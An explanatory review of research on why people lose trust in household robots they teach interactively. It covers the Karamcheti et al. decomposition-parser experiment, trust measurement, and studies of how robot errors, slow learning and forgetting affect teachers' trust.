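# Why people lose trust in robots they have taught, and what showing them the robot's learning can do

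## What is a robot taught by its user, and what does it mean to trust one?

Interactive teaching is teaching a robot during use. A person demonstrates a job, corrects an attempt, gives spoken instructions or writes a short program, and the robot updates as they go. Engineers instead program most robots in advance or train them on recorded data before they reach a user. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that such preparation will not be enough for homes and other places full of people, where robots will meet unforeseen situations and owners will want things done their own way. Their definition of the field requires the robot's performance on a task to improve because of the interaction. A kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets an unfamiliar tool fits this definition, but a robot that runs a classifier trained elsewhere does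 not, even if it talks to people.

Teaching a robot this way has become fairly easy, but people often trust the robot less after seeing it make a mistake, and return to commands they know will work. One explanation, suggested by an experiment with a simulated household robot, is that they cannot see what the robot has learned. How much of its learning they could see depends on how they taught it.

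### Teaching a robot to wash a mug

A household robot might come with a few primitives, which are basic actions it can perform before any teaching, such as "pick up the mug" or "turn on the tap". Its owner might want it to wash the mug.

The owner can teach the robot to wash a mug by taking hold of its arm and moving it through the job, closing the gripper on the mug, carrying it to the sink, tilting it under the water and setting it on the rack. Roboticists call this kinesthetic teaching. The robot records a demonstration, which is a list of states (where the arm and the mug were) paired with actions (what the arm did next). Driving the arm by remote control, with a joystick or virtual-reality equipment, produces the same sort of list. If the robot instead watches a person wash the mug, it has to convert the movements of a human hand into movements of its own gripper. Chai, Cakmak and Sidner,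 in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, call this the retargeting problem. Kinesthetic teaching and remote control avoid it, but they point out that the teacher then needs a good understanding of what the arm can do.

One demonstration also doesn't show which of its details matter. If the owner happened to add soap before running the water, the robot records that order. To learn that the order is optional, it needs either more demonstrations in a different order or a single spoken sentence telling it so.

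Corrections start from the robot's own attempt at a task. If it holds the mug too high and splashes the counter, the owner pushes the arm down or says "lower". This is quicker than a fresh demonstration, though the owner has to spot what went wrong and be able to express it. Evaluative feedback takes even less effort. The owner watches and marks the attempt good or bad, and the learning algorithm makes behaviour marked good more likely. But as Baraka and colleagues note, a mark gives little guidance about what to do instead, and a distracted teacher may mark the same action differently on two occasions.

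In decomposition, the user teaches the robot a new command by explaining it in language the robot already understands. If the owner says "wash the mug" and the robot has no such command, the owner breaks it into steps the robot knows: pick up the mug, hold it under the tap, turn on the tap, turn it off, put the mug on the rack. "Wash the mug" is then a taught phrase, a higher-level command that the user has defined. Chai and colleagues imagine a household robot called Mia whose owner teaches it to "grind the onion" by cutting it in half, putting the pieces in the blender and pressing the top button. Mia can then also grind a carrot. Applying a routine taught once to a new object or situation is called one-shot generalisation, and it is much of the appeal of teaching because the user doesn't have to teach the routine again for each object.

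The owner can also write the same steps as a short program, perhaps by dragging blocks around a screen. A program can easily express things that are hard to show in a demonstration, such as a condition (if the mug is still dirty, scrub again) or a loop over every mug in the sink.

After being taught, the robot keeps a learned routine, which can take different forms. Decomposition and programming usually leave an explicit program, which is a sequence of named steps, possibly with branches. Demonstrations, corrections and evaluations more often train a policy, which is a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. Chai and colleagues write it as π(s) → a, where s is the perceived state and a is the action. In a neural policy, a neural network computes that function, so the routine consists of a large set of numerical weights, and no single weight represents a step such as "turn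 on the tap". A robot may also store only the goal (mug clean, mug on rack) and plan its own steps each time.

The way a user teaches a robot does not strictly determine how the robot stores what it learns. Some systems turn demonstrations into flow diagrams, and others feed spoken instructions to a neural network. Even a well-organized program is built from primitive actions, and the grasping action used in "pick up the mug" may itself be a neural policy.

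### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in a robot like this one is a person's expectation that it will do what they ask. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing over the mug or using the taught phrase. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See took this distinction from older psychological work on attitudes and behaviour. Most later automation researchers adopted their definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand.

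Some people also say they distrust an AI system's moral advice but still revise their judgements in line with it, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Because people's behaviour doesn't always show whether they trust a system, an owner who stops saying "wash the mug" may have lost trust in the routine or may just have found it slow.

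A robot's trustworthiness is how well it merits the expectation. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, because people judge trustworthiness from limited cues and can get it wrong. They also report a philosophical objection that real trust requires a partner capable of good will or commitment, so people can only rely on a machine, not trust it. The objection has force against richer notions of trust but little against trust as expectation, because an owner can expect a clean mug without crediting the robot with good will.

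Experimental research on trust in machines owes much to Muir, who in 1987 and 1994 adapted theories of trust between people. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir took the idea that trust includes an expectation of competence from sociology, and the idea that trust grows in three stages from research on close relationships. The stages are predictability of particular acts, dependability of the partner's general character, and faith about situations not yet met. Muir and Moray then tested the model with operators of a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, who could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that they used automation they trusted and watched it less closely. Any sign of incompetence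 lowered trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The order in which trust develops is less certain, because when Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 students, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, contrary to the original result.

A user's trust in a robot should be calibrated rather than simply high, meaning that it should match how likely the robot is to succeed at each request. Trust that exceeds the robot's ability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust". Their examples come from industry and transport. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential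 benefit.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, observed undertrust in a table-clearing task. The robot could clear every object, but inexperienced participants stopped its arm on the way to the wine glass because they feared the glass would break. The task's scoring shows why reliance is an imperfect guide to trust. The robot earned 3 points for clearing the glass and lost 9 for breaking it, while a fish can earned 2 points or lost 4. Stepping in scored zero, so letting the robot proceed scores better on average if its chance of success is above two thirds for the can and three quarters for the glass. Someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of success with either object should leave it the can but take the glass themselves, even though they trust it equally with both.

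Trust also has to be calibrated for each kind of task, not just on average. Suppose the robot succeeds with 95% of mugs and 45% of pans, and its owner expects a 70% success rate with either. If mugs and pans come up equally often, the owner is right on average but undertrusts the robot with mugs and overtrusts it with pans. The owner's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the machine's functions. They also describe temporal specificity, which is trust that keeps up as the machine's ability changes.

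### How researchers measure it

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. The version of Muir's questionnaire that Chen and colleagues used has four questions, answered on a seven-point scale: how far people can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses two scales. On one, people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. On the other, they report, for instance, whether its movements made them uneasy. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) tested four proposed dimensions of trust on 798 participants and found that two dimensions fitted the results better: whether a robot is reliable and capable,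 which matters far more for washing-up, and whether it is ethical and sincere.

Researchers define and measure trust in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Two studies that both report a fall in trust may have measured different things. Of 34 articles that de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, ten gave no definition of trust and nine measured it with questions the researchers had written themselves. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, warn that a measure may capture a different facet of trust from the one the researchers intended, or miss the effect of their experiment.

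The timing of a trust questionnaire matters as much as its wording. A questionnaire given only at the end of a session measures how much people trust the robot, but not how that trust changed. Part of that trust predates the session, since people differ in how readily they trust machines in general, so a study of trust lost through a mistake also needs a rating from before the mistake. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used the same 14-item scale at five points in the experiment, and Chen and colleagues took a new rating after each object. Ratings after every trial let researchers tie a drop in trust to a particular failure, but they also make people think about trust more than they would at home.

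Behavioural measures don't require asking people questions. Researchers count how often people intervene, take back control or, with a taught robot, choose a taught phrase over the primitives that compose it. These counts show what people do when something is at stake, but as the wine glass example shows, they can change with the stakes even when trust doesn't. Collecting both ratings and behaviour is therefore much better than collecting either alone.

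### What is different about a robot that learns

Most of these tools grew up around machines whose functions stay fixed. A model that Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad discuss in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* shows the usual picture in its simplest form:

T(t+1) = T(t) + γ(E(t) − T(t))

Here T(t) is trust at interaction t, E(t) is how good that interaction was, and γ sets how much one interaction changes trust. If trust is 0.8, the robot fails completely (E = 0) and γ is 0.25, trust drops to 0.6. (Their refined model adds perceived risk and people's dislike of ambiguity.) The rule represents trust in the whole robot as a single number, which makes sense if every interaction is evidence about the same thing.

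A taught robot's competence changes during use, so yesterday's failure may concern a routine that the owner has since corrected. Trust should then recover faster than the record of past failures alone would justify. Standard questions about trust can also be misleading. One item in the robot version of Muir's questionnaire printed in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) concerns how far the robot will "respond similarly to similar circumstances at different points in time". A robot that spilled on Monday and, after a correction, washed up properly on Tuesday deserves a low score on that item, even though it has become more trustworthy.

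The user also partly determines what the robot does. Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base trust: performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The owner who broke "wash the mug" into steps supplied much of the process and all of the purpose. If they forgot to include "turn off the tap", the robot can follow its instructions perfectly and still flood the kitchen. That might be a reason to trust the robot less, or only this one routine, and the owner may not be able to tell which.

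Users also have to judge how much a robot's result on one task tells them about another. In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components. That pattern was sensible, and operators could manage it because a pump is visibly separate from a heater. The divisions between a taught robot's skills are not visible. "Wash the mug" and "wash the pan" might run the same stored steps, or the second might depend on a guess about how pans resemble mugs. A success with the mug is good evidence about the pan in the first case but rather poor evidence in the second, and the user can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the robot.

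### Transparency, explanation and inspection

Transparency is the degree to which a user can find out what the robot has learned and what it will do. It is a property of the robot and its interface, so it can be high even if the user never looks. An explanation is a message that gives reasons for an action, such as "I rinsed the mug again because I could still detect coffee". Inspection is the user reading, previewing or testing a learned routine.

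The imaginary robot Mia, described by Chai and colleagues, has all of these. It shows its internal representation of a task without being asked, its owners can ask it "what", "why" and "how" questions, and the technician who installs it runs each new skill under various conditions to check that the skill is robust. A real robot can have some of these without the others. An owner can read every line of a stored program and find no reason given for any of them. A robot can give a fluent explanation that misdescribes the routine it runs, and an owner who only hears the explanation has no way to notice. A neural policy has no steps to read, so the owner can inspect it only through previews and trials, and after a trial with one mug must still judge how well the result predicts what the robot will do with a pan.

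## What happened when people taught a simulated household robot new phrases?

The claim that people go back to familiar commands because they can't see what a robot has learned comes from an experiment designed to test something else. *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020) tested whether a new language system could learn commands from ordinary users. Forty crowdworkers gave chores to a simulated household robot, half using the new system and half using an older kind. Both groups could teach the robot new phrases by breaking them down into simpler commands. On most chores, teaching the robot saved users little effort, and the authors suggested that low trust was part of the reason.

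Their system was a semantic parser, a program that converts sentences into instructions a machine can run. A parser based on fixed grammar rules can learn a new command reliably from one example, but if a user teaches it "wash the coffee mug", it may fail on "clean the mug". A neural sequence-to-sequence parser, which learns to translate a string of words into a string of actions, copes better with varied wording but needs far more examples than the handful one user supplies. The researchers trained such a network on basic commands alone. When they gave it "wash the coffee mug", it produced the action "open the mug", which the simulator couldn't carry out.

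The researchers wanted to combine the strengths of both. They took the teaching method from Voxelurn, a block-building program. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) reports that Voxelurn's users came to give most of their commands in language that users had taught it. The researchers also wanted the robot to have two abilities they considered key to trust. It should say when it doesn't understand instead of guessing (refusal), and it should generalise from a single example (one-shot generalisation), so that a lesson with a mug would also cover a tomato.

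### How the robot learned "wash the coffee mug"

The robot started with six primitive actions: go to an object, pick it up, open it, close it, turn it on or off, and put it in or on something else. The parser started with 44 seed examples, which paired simple phrases such as "pick up the mug" with these actions.

Suppose a user begins with "wash the coffee mug". The parser first looks up "coffee mug" in a prewritten list of typical names, finds the object type Mug, and replaces the name with a placeholder, which leaves "wash OBJECT". If a name fits several objects, as "table" fits a dining table, a coffee table and a side table, the parser picks the closest one. It also drops small words, including "the", "in", "on" and "off", so "turn on the faucet" and "turn off the faucet" become the same phrase. This does no harm because a single primitive flips the switch either way.

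A neural network then converts the phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, and the parser looks for seed examples with similar vectors. The vector for "Wash OBJECT" isn't close to any of theirs, so the robot replies, "I'm sorry - I don't understand!"

The user now has to break washing the mug into smaller steps. "Go to the mug and pick it up" works because the parser splits commands at the word "and" and interprets each half separately. The user then tells the robot to go to the sink, put the mug inside and turn on the faucet.

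Teaching happens after the task is complete. The system shows the user each phrase that it refused and asks which of the actions that followed make up its meaning. It lists the actions in plain English, such as "go to the mug", and the user selects an unbroken run of them. The system then replaces the mug with the placeholder wherever it occurs in the program. The sink and the faucet stay fixed, because the phrase didn't mention them. In outline, the learned routine is:

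wash OBJECT → go to OBJECT; pick up OBJECT; go to Sink; put OBJECT in Sink; turn on Faucet

Before the next task, the system retrains the network on everything this user has taught it. The training data are pairs of phrases, labelled by whether they call for the same program. Most pairs don't match, so the system samples the matching ones more often to even out the numbers. Retraining took between 28 and 63 seconds on a small cloud computer. Each user had a separate copy of the parser, so one person's teaching never affected anyone else's robot.

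In the next task, the user can say "wash the tomato". The parser reduces this to "wash OBJECT", finds the taught phrase and runs that phrase's program with the tomato as the object.

Sometimes several programs fit a command. The system discards any that the simulator can't run, such as one that picks up a mug when the robot is already holding something. A second neural network then chooses among the rest, taking into account the state of the objects involved.

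### When the robot refused

The parser's decision to accept or refuse a phrase depends on how similar it is to the phrases already in store. If φ(f) is the vector for phrase f, the network estimates the probability that phrases f and f′ call for the same program as

p(f, f′) = σ(a · cos(φ(f), φ(f′)) + b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The network learns the numbers a and b during training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Computing this probability for every stored phrase would be slow, so the parser searches for nearby vectors instead. If no stored phrase lies within a distance τ of the new one, the robot refuses. The paper treats this as equivalent to refusing when the probability is too low, because closer vectors get higher probabilities.

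A small τ makes the robot refuse many phrases it would have handled correctly, and a large τ makes it guess more often. Karamcheti and colleagues used a separate set of validation phrases to choose a τ at which 90% of the programs the parser accepted were correct. As an invented example, suppose the parser accepts 20 phrases and gets 19 right with a τ of 0.2, accepts 30 and gets 27 right with 0.3, and accepts 40 and gets 33 right with 0.4. The rule would choose 0.3, since 27 out of 30 is 90%.

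This assurance is limited because the validation collection came only from seed examples. The 90% therefore describes how well the parser recognised basic commands, not variations on phrases that users had taught. The threshold τ also had a minimum of 0.15, to stop the parser refusing phrases it was moderately confident about. This minimum took precedence if the 90% rule called for a stricter threshold.

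Users also could not see where the threshold was. Someone who had taught the robot "wash the coffee mug" had to say "clean the plate" to find out whether it was close enough.

### From the spoon to the table

The parser removes the names of objects before it measures the distance between phrases. "Wash the coffee mug" and "wash the tomato" therefore become the same phrase, with a distance of zero, and the parser accepts the second as readily as the first. This makes its one-shot generalisation reliable, but the parser also generalises to objects that need different treatment.

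The paper anticipates this problem. If a user teaches "wash the spoon" and then says "wash the table", a system like this one will try to put the table in the sink. The refusal threshold can't prevent this, because "wash the table" is also at distance zero from the taught phrase. The simulator's check for programs that can't run might catch an attempt to pick up a table, but not a program that runs without error and ruins something, as "wash the book" presumably would.

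Karamcheti and colleagues note that people who teach the robot to wash a mug implicitly expect it to handle "wash the tomato" and even "clean the plate". The robot will probably manage the tomato, but whether it can clean the plate depends on how close the network has placed "clean" to "wash". A user who has watched it wash a mug and a tomato might reasonably conclude that it knows what washing is, when it only has a list of steps in which the object can be changed.

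This parser is now outdated, because language models can work out many chores without being taught the steps. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) gave a small model single instructions for similar chores. It completed 44% of them, or 49% when a second model checked each proposed action. Such a model would probably not try to put a table in a sink. The researchers behind the household robot study later built Vocal Sandbox, which also uses a language model and shows users its plan for approval, according to Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024).

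The parser has since been superseded, but users still have the same difficulty. Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) write in *ProVox* that systems of this sort, including Vocal Sandbox, still leave people to discover what they can say by trial and error or in long practice sessions.

### The experiment

The 2020 participants used a two-dimensional web page modelled on AI2-THOR, a household simulator. The page kept the simulator's objects and their properties but left out the 3D graphics and the layout of the rooms. When the robot misunderstood a command, the user lost a little time and had to give some extra commands, but nothing real could break, so the study was only a mild test of trust.

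The chores came from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven types of task for testing whether machines can follow household instructions. In the simplest, the robot puts an object somewhere. In three others, it puts two objects in the same place, puts an object in a container and moves the container, or examines an object under a lamp. The remaining three require it to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it down. *ESCAPE* (2026) gives the example of placing a chilled potato on the dining table.

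Karamcheti and colleagues recruited 20 people for each system through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked each person to do five tasks of one assigned type in a row, with different rooms and objects, so each system had about three people per task type. All participants were in the United States, had completed more than 5,000 jobs and had an approval rating of at least 98%. They were paid $5 for a session that took 23 minutes on average. Because the fee was fixed, they had a reason to finish quickly.

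The comparison group used a neural sequence-to-sequence parser with a grammar in front of it. The parser received only the commands that the grammar couldn't interpret as one of the primitives. The grammar was included because users got stuck without it. The teaching procedure was the same for both groups.

The study used three measures. One was the number of distinct phrases each parser had been given, starting from the 44 seeds, which showed whether people kept teaching. Another was the number of actions each command produced. "Go to the mug" produces one, a taught phrase for washing might produce five, and a refused command produces none.

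The main measure was the number of commands a user gave divided by the number of primitive actions the task required. For a task that needs 12 actions, a user who gives 12 commands has a ratio of 1, and a user who finishes in three commands by using taught phrases has a ratio of 0.25. Failed commands count too, so a user who tries four phrases that the robot refuses and then gives 12 basic commands has a ratio of about 1.33.

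### Little saved on most chores, a lot on one

Users of both systems taught a moderate number of phrases, and their commands produced more actions as they went on. But the average ratio for both systems settled near 1, which means that, on average, people gave about as many commands as if they had never taught the robot anything. For the new parser, the ratio dipped slightly below 1 after the fifth task.

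Three people who used the new parser on the cooling task, which takes at least 12 primitive actions, had very different results. They taught many more phrases than baseline users with the same chore and finished with a ratio of about 0.2, or two or three commands for a 12-action task. If the overall average gives all 20 users equal weight, the other 17 must have finished with an average ratio of about 1.1, slightly worse than giving one basic command per action.

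Karamcheti and colleagues infer from the overall ratio that users were defaulting to basic commands. This is plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it. With the new parser, a user could halve the number of commands without using a taught phrase, by joining basic commands in pairs with "and". Another user could rely heavily on taught phrases and still end up with a ratio near 1 after several refusals.

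Better evidence comes from a count of which component interpreted each command in the baseline system. The grammar handled 713 of the 793 successfully parsed commands (89.9%), and the neural network handled the rest. (The paper gives the remainder as 70, but 793 minus 713 is 80, which matches its figure of 10.1%.) The grammar covered only the basic commands, or primitives, so these made up about nine in ten of the successfully parsed commands.

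However, this count comes from the system whose network handled new phrases poorly. Its users had good reason to stick to primitives, and the count would leave out any phrase the network couldn't parse. The paper gives no equivalent breakdown for the new parser, so the clearest evidence of people falling back on primitives comes from the robot that was worse at learning.

### Were users put off by what they couldn't see?

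The paper's explanation begins with the gap between what users expect from a single lesson and what the parser can do with it. The paper argues that users find it hard to understand what the system has learned after they teach it a phrase, and that this lack of transparency affects their trust. When the robot then misinterprets a taught phrase, users go back to wording they are already confident it will handle, which in this experiment was usually a primitive.

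The parser gave users a lot to be unsure about. If "clean the plate" went wrong, the user might suspect that the robot had forgotten the lesson, that it treated "clean" and "wash" as different, or that the routine didn't suit plates. Each problem would call for a different response, and nothing in the teaching procedure would help the user tell which one had occurred. "Pick up the plate" doesn't raise these doubts, so a user could prefer it without distrusting the whole robot.

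But the study didn't test this explanation. It didn't measure trust, so it couldn't show that trust fell. It didn't report how often the robot misinterpreted a taught phrase, or compare what users said after a mistake with what they said after a success. It also didn't vary transparency. The two groups had different parsers but the same teaching procedure, and neither group got a special display of what the robot had learned. The paper describes the retreat to safe phrasing as mirroring its results, but those results show a low rate of reuse, which could have other causes.

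The design of the task may itself have pushed people towards primitives (basic commands) after a mistake, because users couldn't reset the room. If the robot put a mug in the fridge by mistake, they had to tell it to open the fridge and take the mug out. Basic commands were the obvious way to do that, even for someone who understood the parser perfectly.

Correcting a taught phrase was also difficult. The teaching screen showed only phrases that the robot had refused, so a phrase that it accepted but acted on wrongly didn't come up for teaching. Even a user who knew exactly what had gone wrong had no direct way to fix it, and could sensibly give up on the phrase. A better view of the robot's learning would not have been enough for that user, who also needed a way to change what it had learned.

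It is also somewhat unclear which behaviour needs explaining, because Karamcheti and colleagues report two kinds. Some people taught new phrases but didn't reuse them effectively, while others defaulted to primitives instead of trying to teach. A bad experience with a taught phrase could explain the first group's behaviour. People who never taught a phrase had no such experience, but they may have already doubted that the robot would learn or seen it misread something else.

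### Were the chores too short to repay teaching?

The paper also suggests a simpler explanation, that teaching wasn't worth the trouble on short tasks. Putting an object somewhere takes only four primitives. Even a taught phrase that covered the whole job would save three commands each time, and the user could use it in at most four more tasks. On a 12-action task, such a phrase would save 11 commands. A crowdworker on a fixed fee could skip teaching on the short task for reasons unrelated to trust in the robot.

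The cooling task fits this account well. Its users had the same parser as the rest of their group and could see no more of what it had learned, yet they taught many phrases and relied on them heavily. This suggests that opacity alone doesn't put people off taught phrases, or at least that people will use a routine they can't inspect if it saves them enough work.

But the length of the task doesn't fully explain the results. Baseline users with the cooling task had just as much to gain from teaching, but they taught significantly fewer phrases and got much less done with each command. The main difference was that their parser was worse at learning from single examples. People seem to have needed both a worthwhile saving and phrases that usually worked.

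These results come from very few people. The paper analyzes one complex task separately, with only three users, and a larger study would be needed, according to the paper, to draw meaningful conclusions about task length. Differences between individuals could account for much of the result, because three patient users who happened to choose phrases that the parser handled well would have produced the same pattern.

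Opacity and effort could also combine to discourage people. A small doubt about whether a phrase will work may put someone off when it saves three commands, but not when it saves 11. The paper proposes testing the method on more open-ended activities such as cooking, where steps like slicing and stirring recur in many recipes and users could build new phrases out of old ones. That would give people a stronger reason to teach. To find out whether opacity also holds them back, researchers would have to give everyone the same chores and parser, but show only some of them what the robot had learned.

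## How far does trust fall when a taught robot makes a mistake?

Karamcheti and colleagues' experiment did not establish whether a robot's mistakes reduce its teacher's trust. Other researchers have tested this by having people teach a robot, causing the robot to make a mistake, and then asking the teachers how much they trusted it. Trust fell in these experiments, even after a small mistake by a robot that had been improving. The best figures for the size of the drop come from experiments with robots that participants hadn't taught. In one of these, a single failure lowered the average trust score by about a quarter.

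### Robots programmed to fail

Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2025) extended an experiment from Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay's *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers* (2021). People taught a robot three tasks, using one of three teaching methods. The researchers had programmed the robot to succeed or fail regardless of how people taught it. When the robot failed, people trusted both the robot and themselves less.

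Fixing the result in advance makes the comparison fair. If the robot had really been learning, careless teachers would have seen more failures than careful ones, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of failure from the effect of careless teaching. But fixing the result also means someone could give a perfect demonstration, watch the robot fail and lose confidence for no good reason. The experiment therefore shows that people treat a robot's failure as evidence about their own teaching, but it doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

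Comparing trust after a success with trust after a failure also doesn't show how far trust has fallen from its starting level, because success raises trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports the rise and the fall separately, though its participants hadn't taught the robot. Average trust started at 65.3 and rose to 76.5 after the robot made a successful delivery with a glad expression, then dropped to 57.0 after a scripted failure. More than half of that 19.5-point drop cancelled the earlier rise, and the rest left trust 8.3 points below its starting level. In a second task, gathering information, trust fell from 74.2 after a success to 54.1 after a failure.

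### A small mistake after steady improvement

In *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) tested whether teachers forgive a small mistake by a robot that is getting better. They first asked 173 people to rate how serious various errors would be when a robot prepared food. They used the ratings to choose a small error and a big one for an online experiment, in which 138 participants taught robots their preferences in food preparation. Every robot improved over several practice rounds, then made no error, the small error or the big error, depending on the participant's group.

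The researchers had expected teachers to overlook the small error, but it significantly reduced trust, and the big error reduced it more. People's personality and their general readiness to trust others were also related to how much they trusted the robot. The small error reduced trust even though the teachers' opinions of the robots had been rising as the robots improved, according to Aliasghari's thesis covering the same work, *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* (2021).

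A 2023 article by the same team gives the same two sample sizes, so it appears to report this experiment again and shouldn't count as a replication.

The updating rule that Alzahrani and colleagues discuss suggests why improvement might not help. Under this rule, trust falls whenever an interaction scores below the person's current trust. Suppose a round with a small mistake scores 0.7, and trust moves a quarter of the way toward each round's score. Trust that has climbed to 0.8 then falls to 0.775, while trust that is still at 0.6 rises to 0.625. The practice rounds may therefore have raised expectations enough to make a small mistake disappointing. Aliasghari and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require having robots that hadn't improved make the same small mistake.

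Some loss of trust is also reasonable here. A teacher who has just seen three good rounds may think the robot has finished learning, and an error in the next round shows that it hasn't. Whether the teachers lost too much trust depends on how often the robot would have made mistakes afterwards, which has no answer because the researchers had scripted its behaviour.

### What moves trust from one trial to the next

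In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots*, Chi and Malle (2023) tracked the trust of 220 participants as they taught a simulated robot over 15 trials. Their trust changed with how well the robot had done on the previous trial, how difficult the task was and how much the robot had learned overall.

Chi and Malle's participants took into account a robot's longer record as well as its latest result, so a failure didn't erase what came before it. If two robots both failed their tenth trial, but one had succeeded in seven of the previous nine and the other in only two, people who judged this way would trust the first more. The updating rule can represent both influences, since the latest result adjusts the trust built up by earlier ones. It leaves out difficulty, even though failing at a hard task is weaker evidence about a robot's ability to do an easy one. These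 teachers did allow for difficulty, so their trust was closer to calibrated than the rule would suggest.

Participants were more cautious about work the robot hadn't yet attempted. Intended reliance, meaning how far people said they would depend on the robot for new tasks, rose only among those who taught faster learners. A person could therefore watch a slow-learning robot improve and still not plan to give it anything new, so they might never find out whether a robot taught to wash a mug can also wash a pan. These were only stated plans, though, and the robots were simulated, so nobody had to deal with the consequences of their mistakes.

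Falling trust may also change how people teach. In a poster from the same year, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle describe two strategies, telling the learner what to do and evaluating what it did. People switched between them according to the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their emerging trust in it. If a robot learns better from instructions than from evaluations, a mistake that leads its teacher to switch strategies could affect how well it is taught afterwards.

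### Does a slow learner lose trust because it is slow?

In a fixed number of trials, a slow learner usually also makes more mistakes. If a fast robot succeeds from the fourth trial onwards and a slow one from the eleventh, their teachers see three and ten failures respectively over 15 trials. Teachers might then rely less on the slow robot because of the number of failures, how long they continued, or a belief that any new task would take just as long to teach. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare robots that fail equally often but in a different order.

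Gietl (2025), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, varied learning speed along with how competent the robot was before any teaching. In virtual reality, 24 people taught a humanoid robot to pick up objects and put them in place. They generally viewed fast learners more favourably, whereas initial competence had only indirect effects. The thesis measured impressions such as likeability, perceived intelligence and safety, so it supports Chi and Malle's finding only indirectly. (Kassem, Gietl and colleagues (2025) examine the same two variables in *RoboTeach*.)

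Teachers' motivation and their confidence in their own teaching depended on whether the robot learned the task, regardless of how quickly it did so. Gietl takes this to mean that any visible progress encourages people to continue. A slow robot may therefore make a poorer impression without its teacher giving up, as long as the teacher can see it improving.

A robot can also get worse by forgetting what it was taught. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an in-person experiment in which 60 participants each taught a Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm, to recognise objects over five sessions. The robot ran one of three learning models, which differed in how well they retained earlier objects. Trust fell significantly when the robot forgot objects it had previously learned, though the researchers had predicted that it would fall over the sessions with all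 three models. Perceived competence and usability fell too, but people didn't find the teaching any more demanding.

This is some of the best evidence that a taught robot's errors reduce trust, because the errors weren't scripted but came from real learning models as people taught a physical robot. Forgetting is a particular problem for teachers, because a robot they taught correctly can fail to recognise the same mug a few days later. But the robot only had to recognise objects, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a robot makes a mistake partway through a learned routine, such as spilling water.

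### Dropping the bottle or binning the thermos

Aliasghari and colleagues compared errors by severity, but the type of error may matter too. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types. In a slip, the robot carries out the right plan badly. In a mistake, it carries out the wrong plan. In a lapse, it loses track of the plan and stalls. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. The participants hadn't taught the robot, and a hidden person was operating it.

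Before each video, people bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Someone who expects the robot to succeed more than half the time should bet on it. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin bet) to 5 (very confident in the robot bet). The table shows how the average score changed after people saw the robot fail, and after they saw it fail and then succeed in the same video.

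| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it (slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up (lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug (mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin (mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin (mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 |

People who saw the robot succeed with no failure raised their score by 1.31.

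The failures listed at the top of the table did the least damage. A bottle left on the table can be binned later, while a thermos thrown in the bin may be lost for good. But people were betting on whether the robot would get the bottle into the bin next time, so they had no reason to consider the loss of a thermos. The bet depended on whether the arm could grip and carry things. One participant who saw the stapler go into the bin believed in the robot's abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item".

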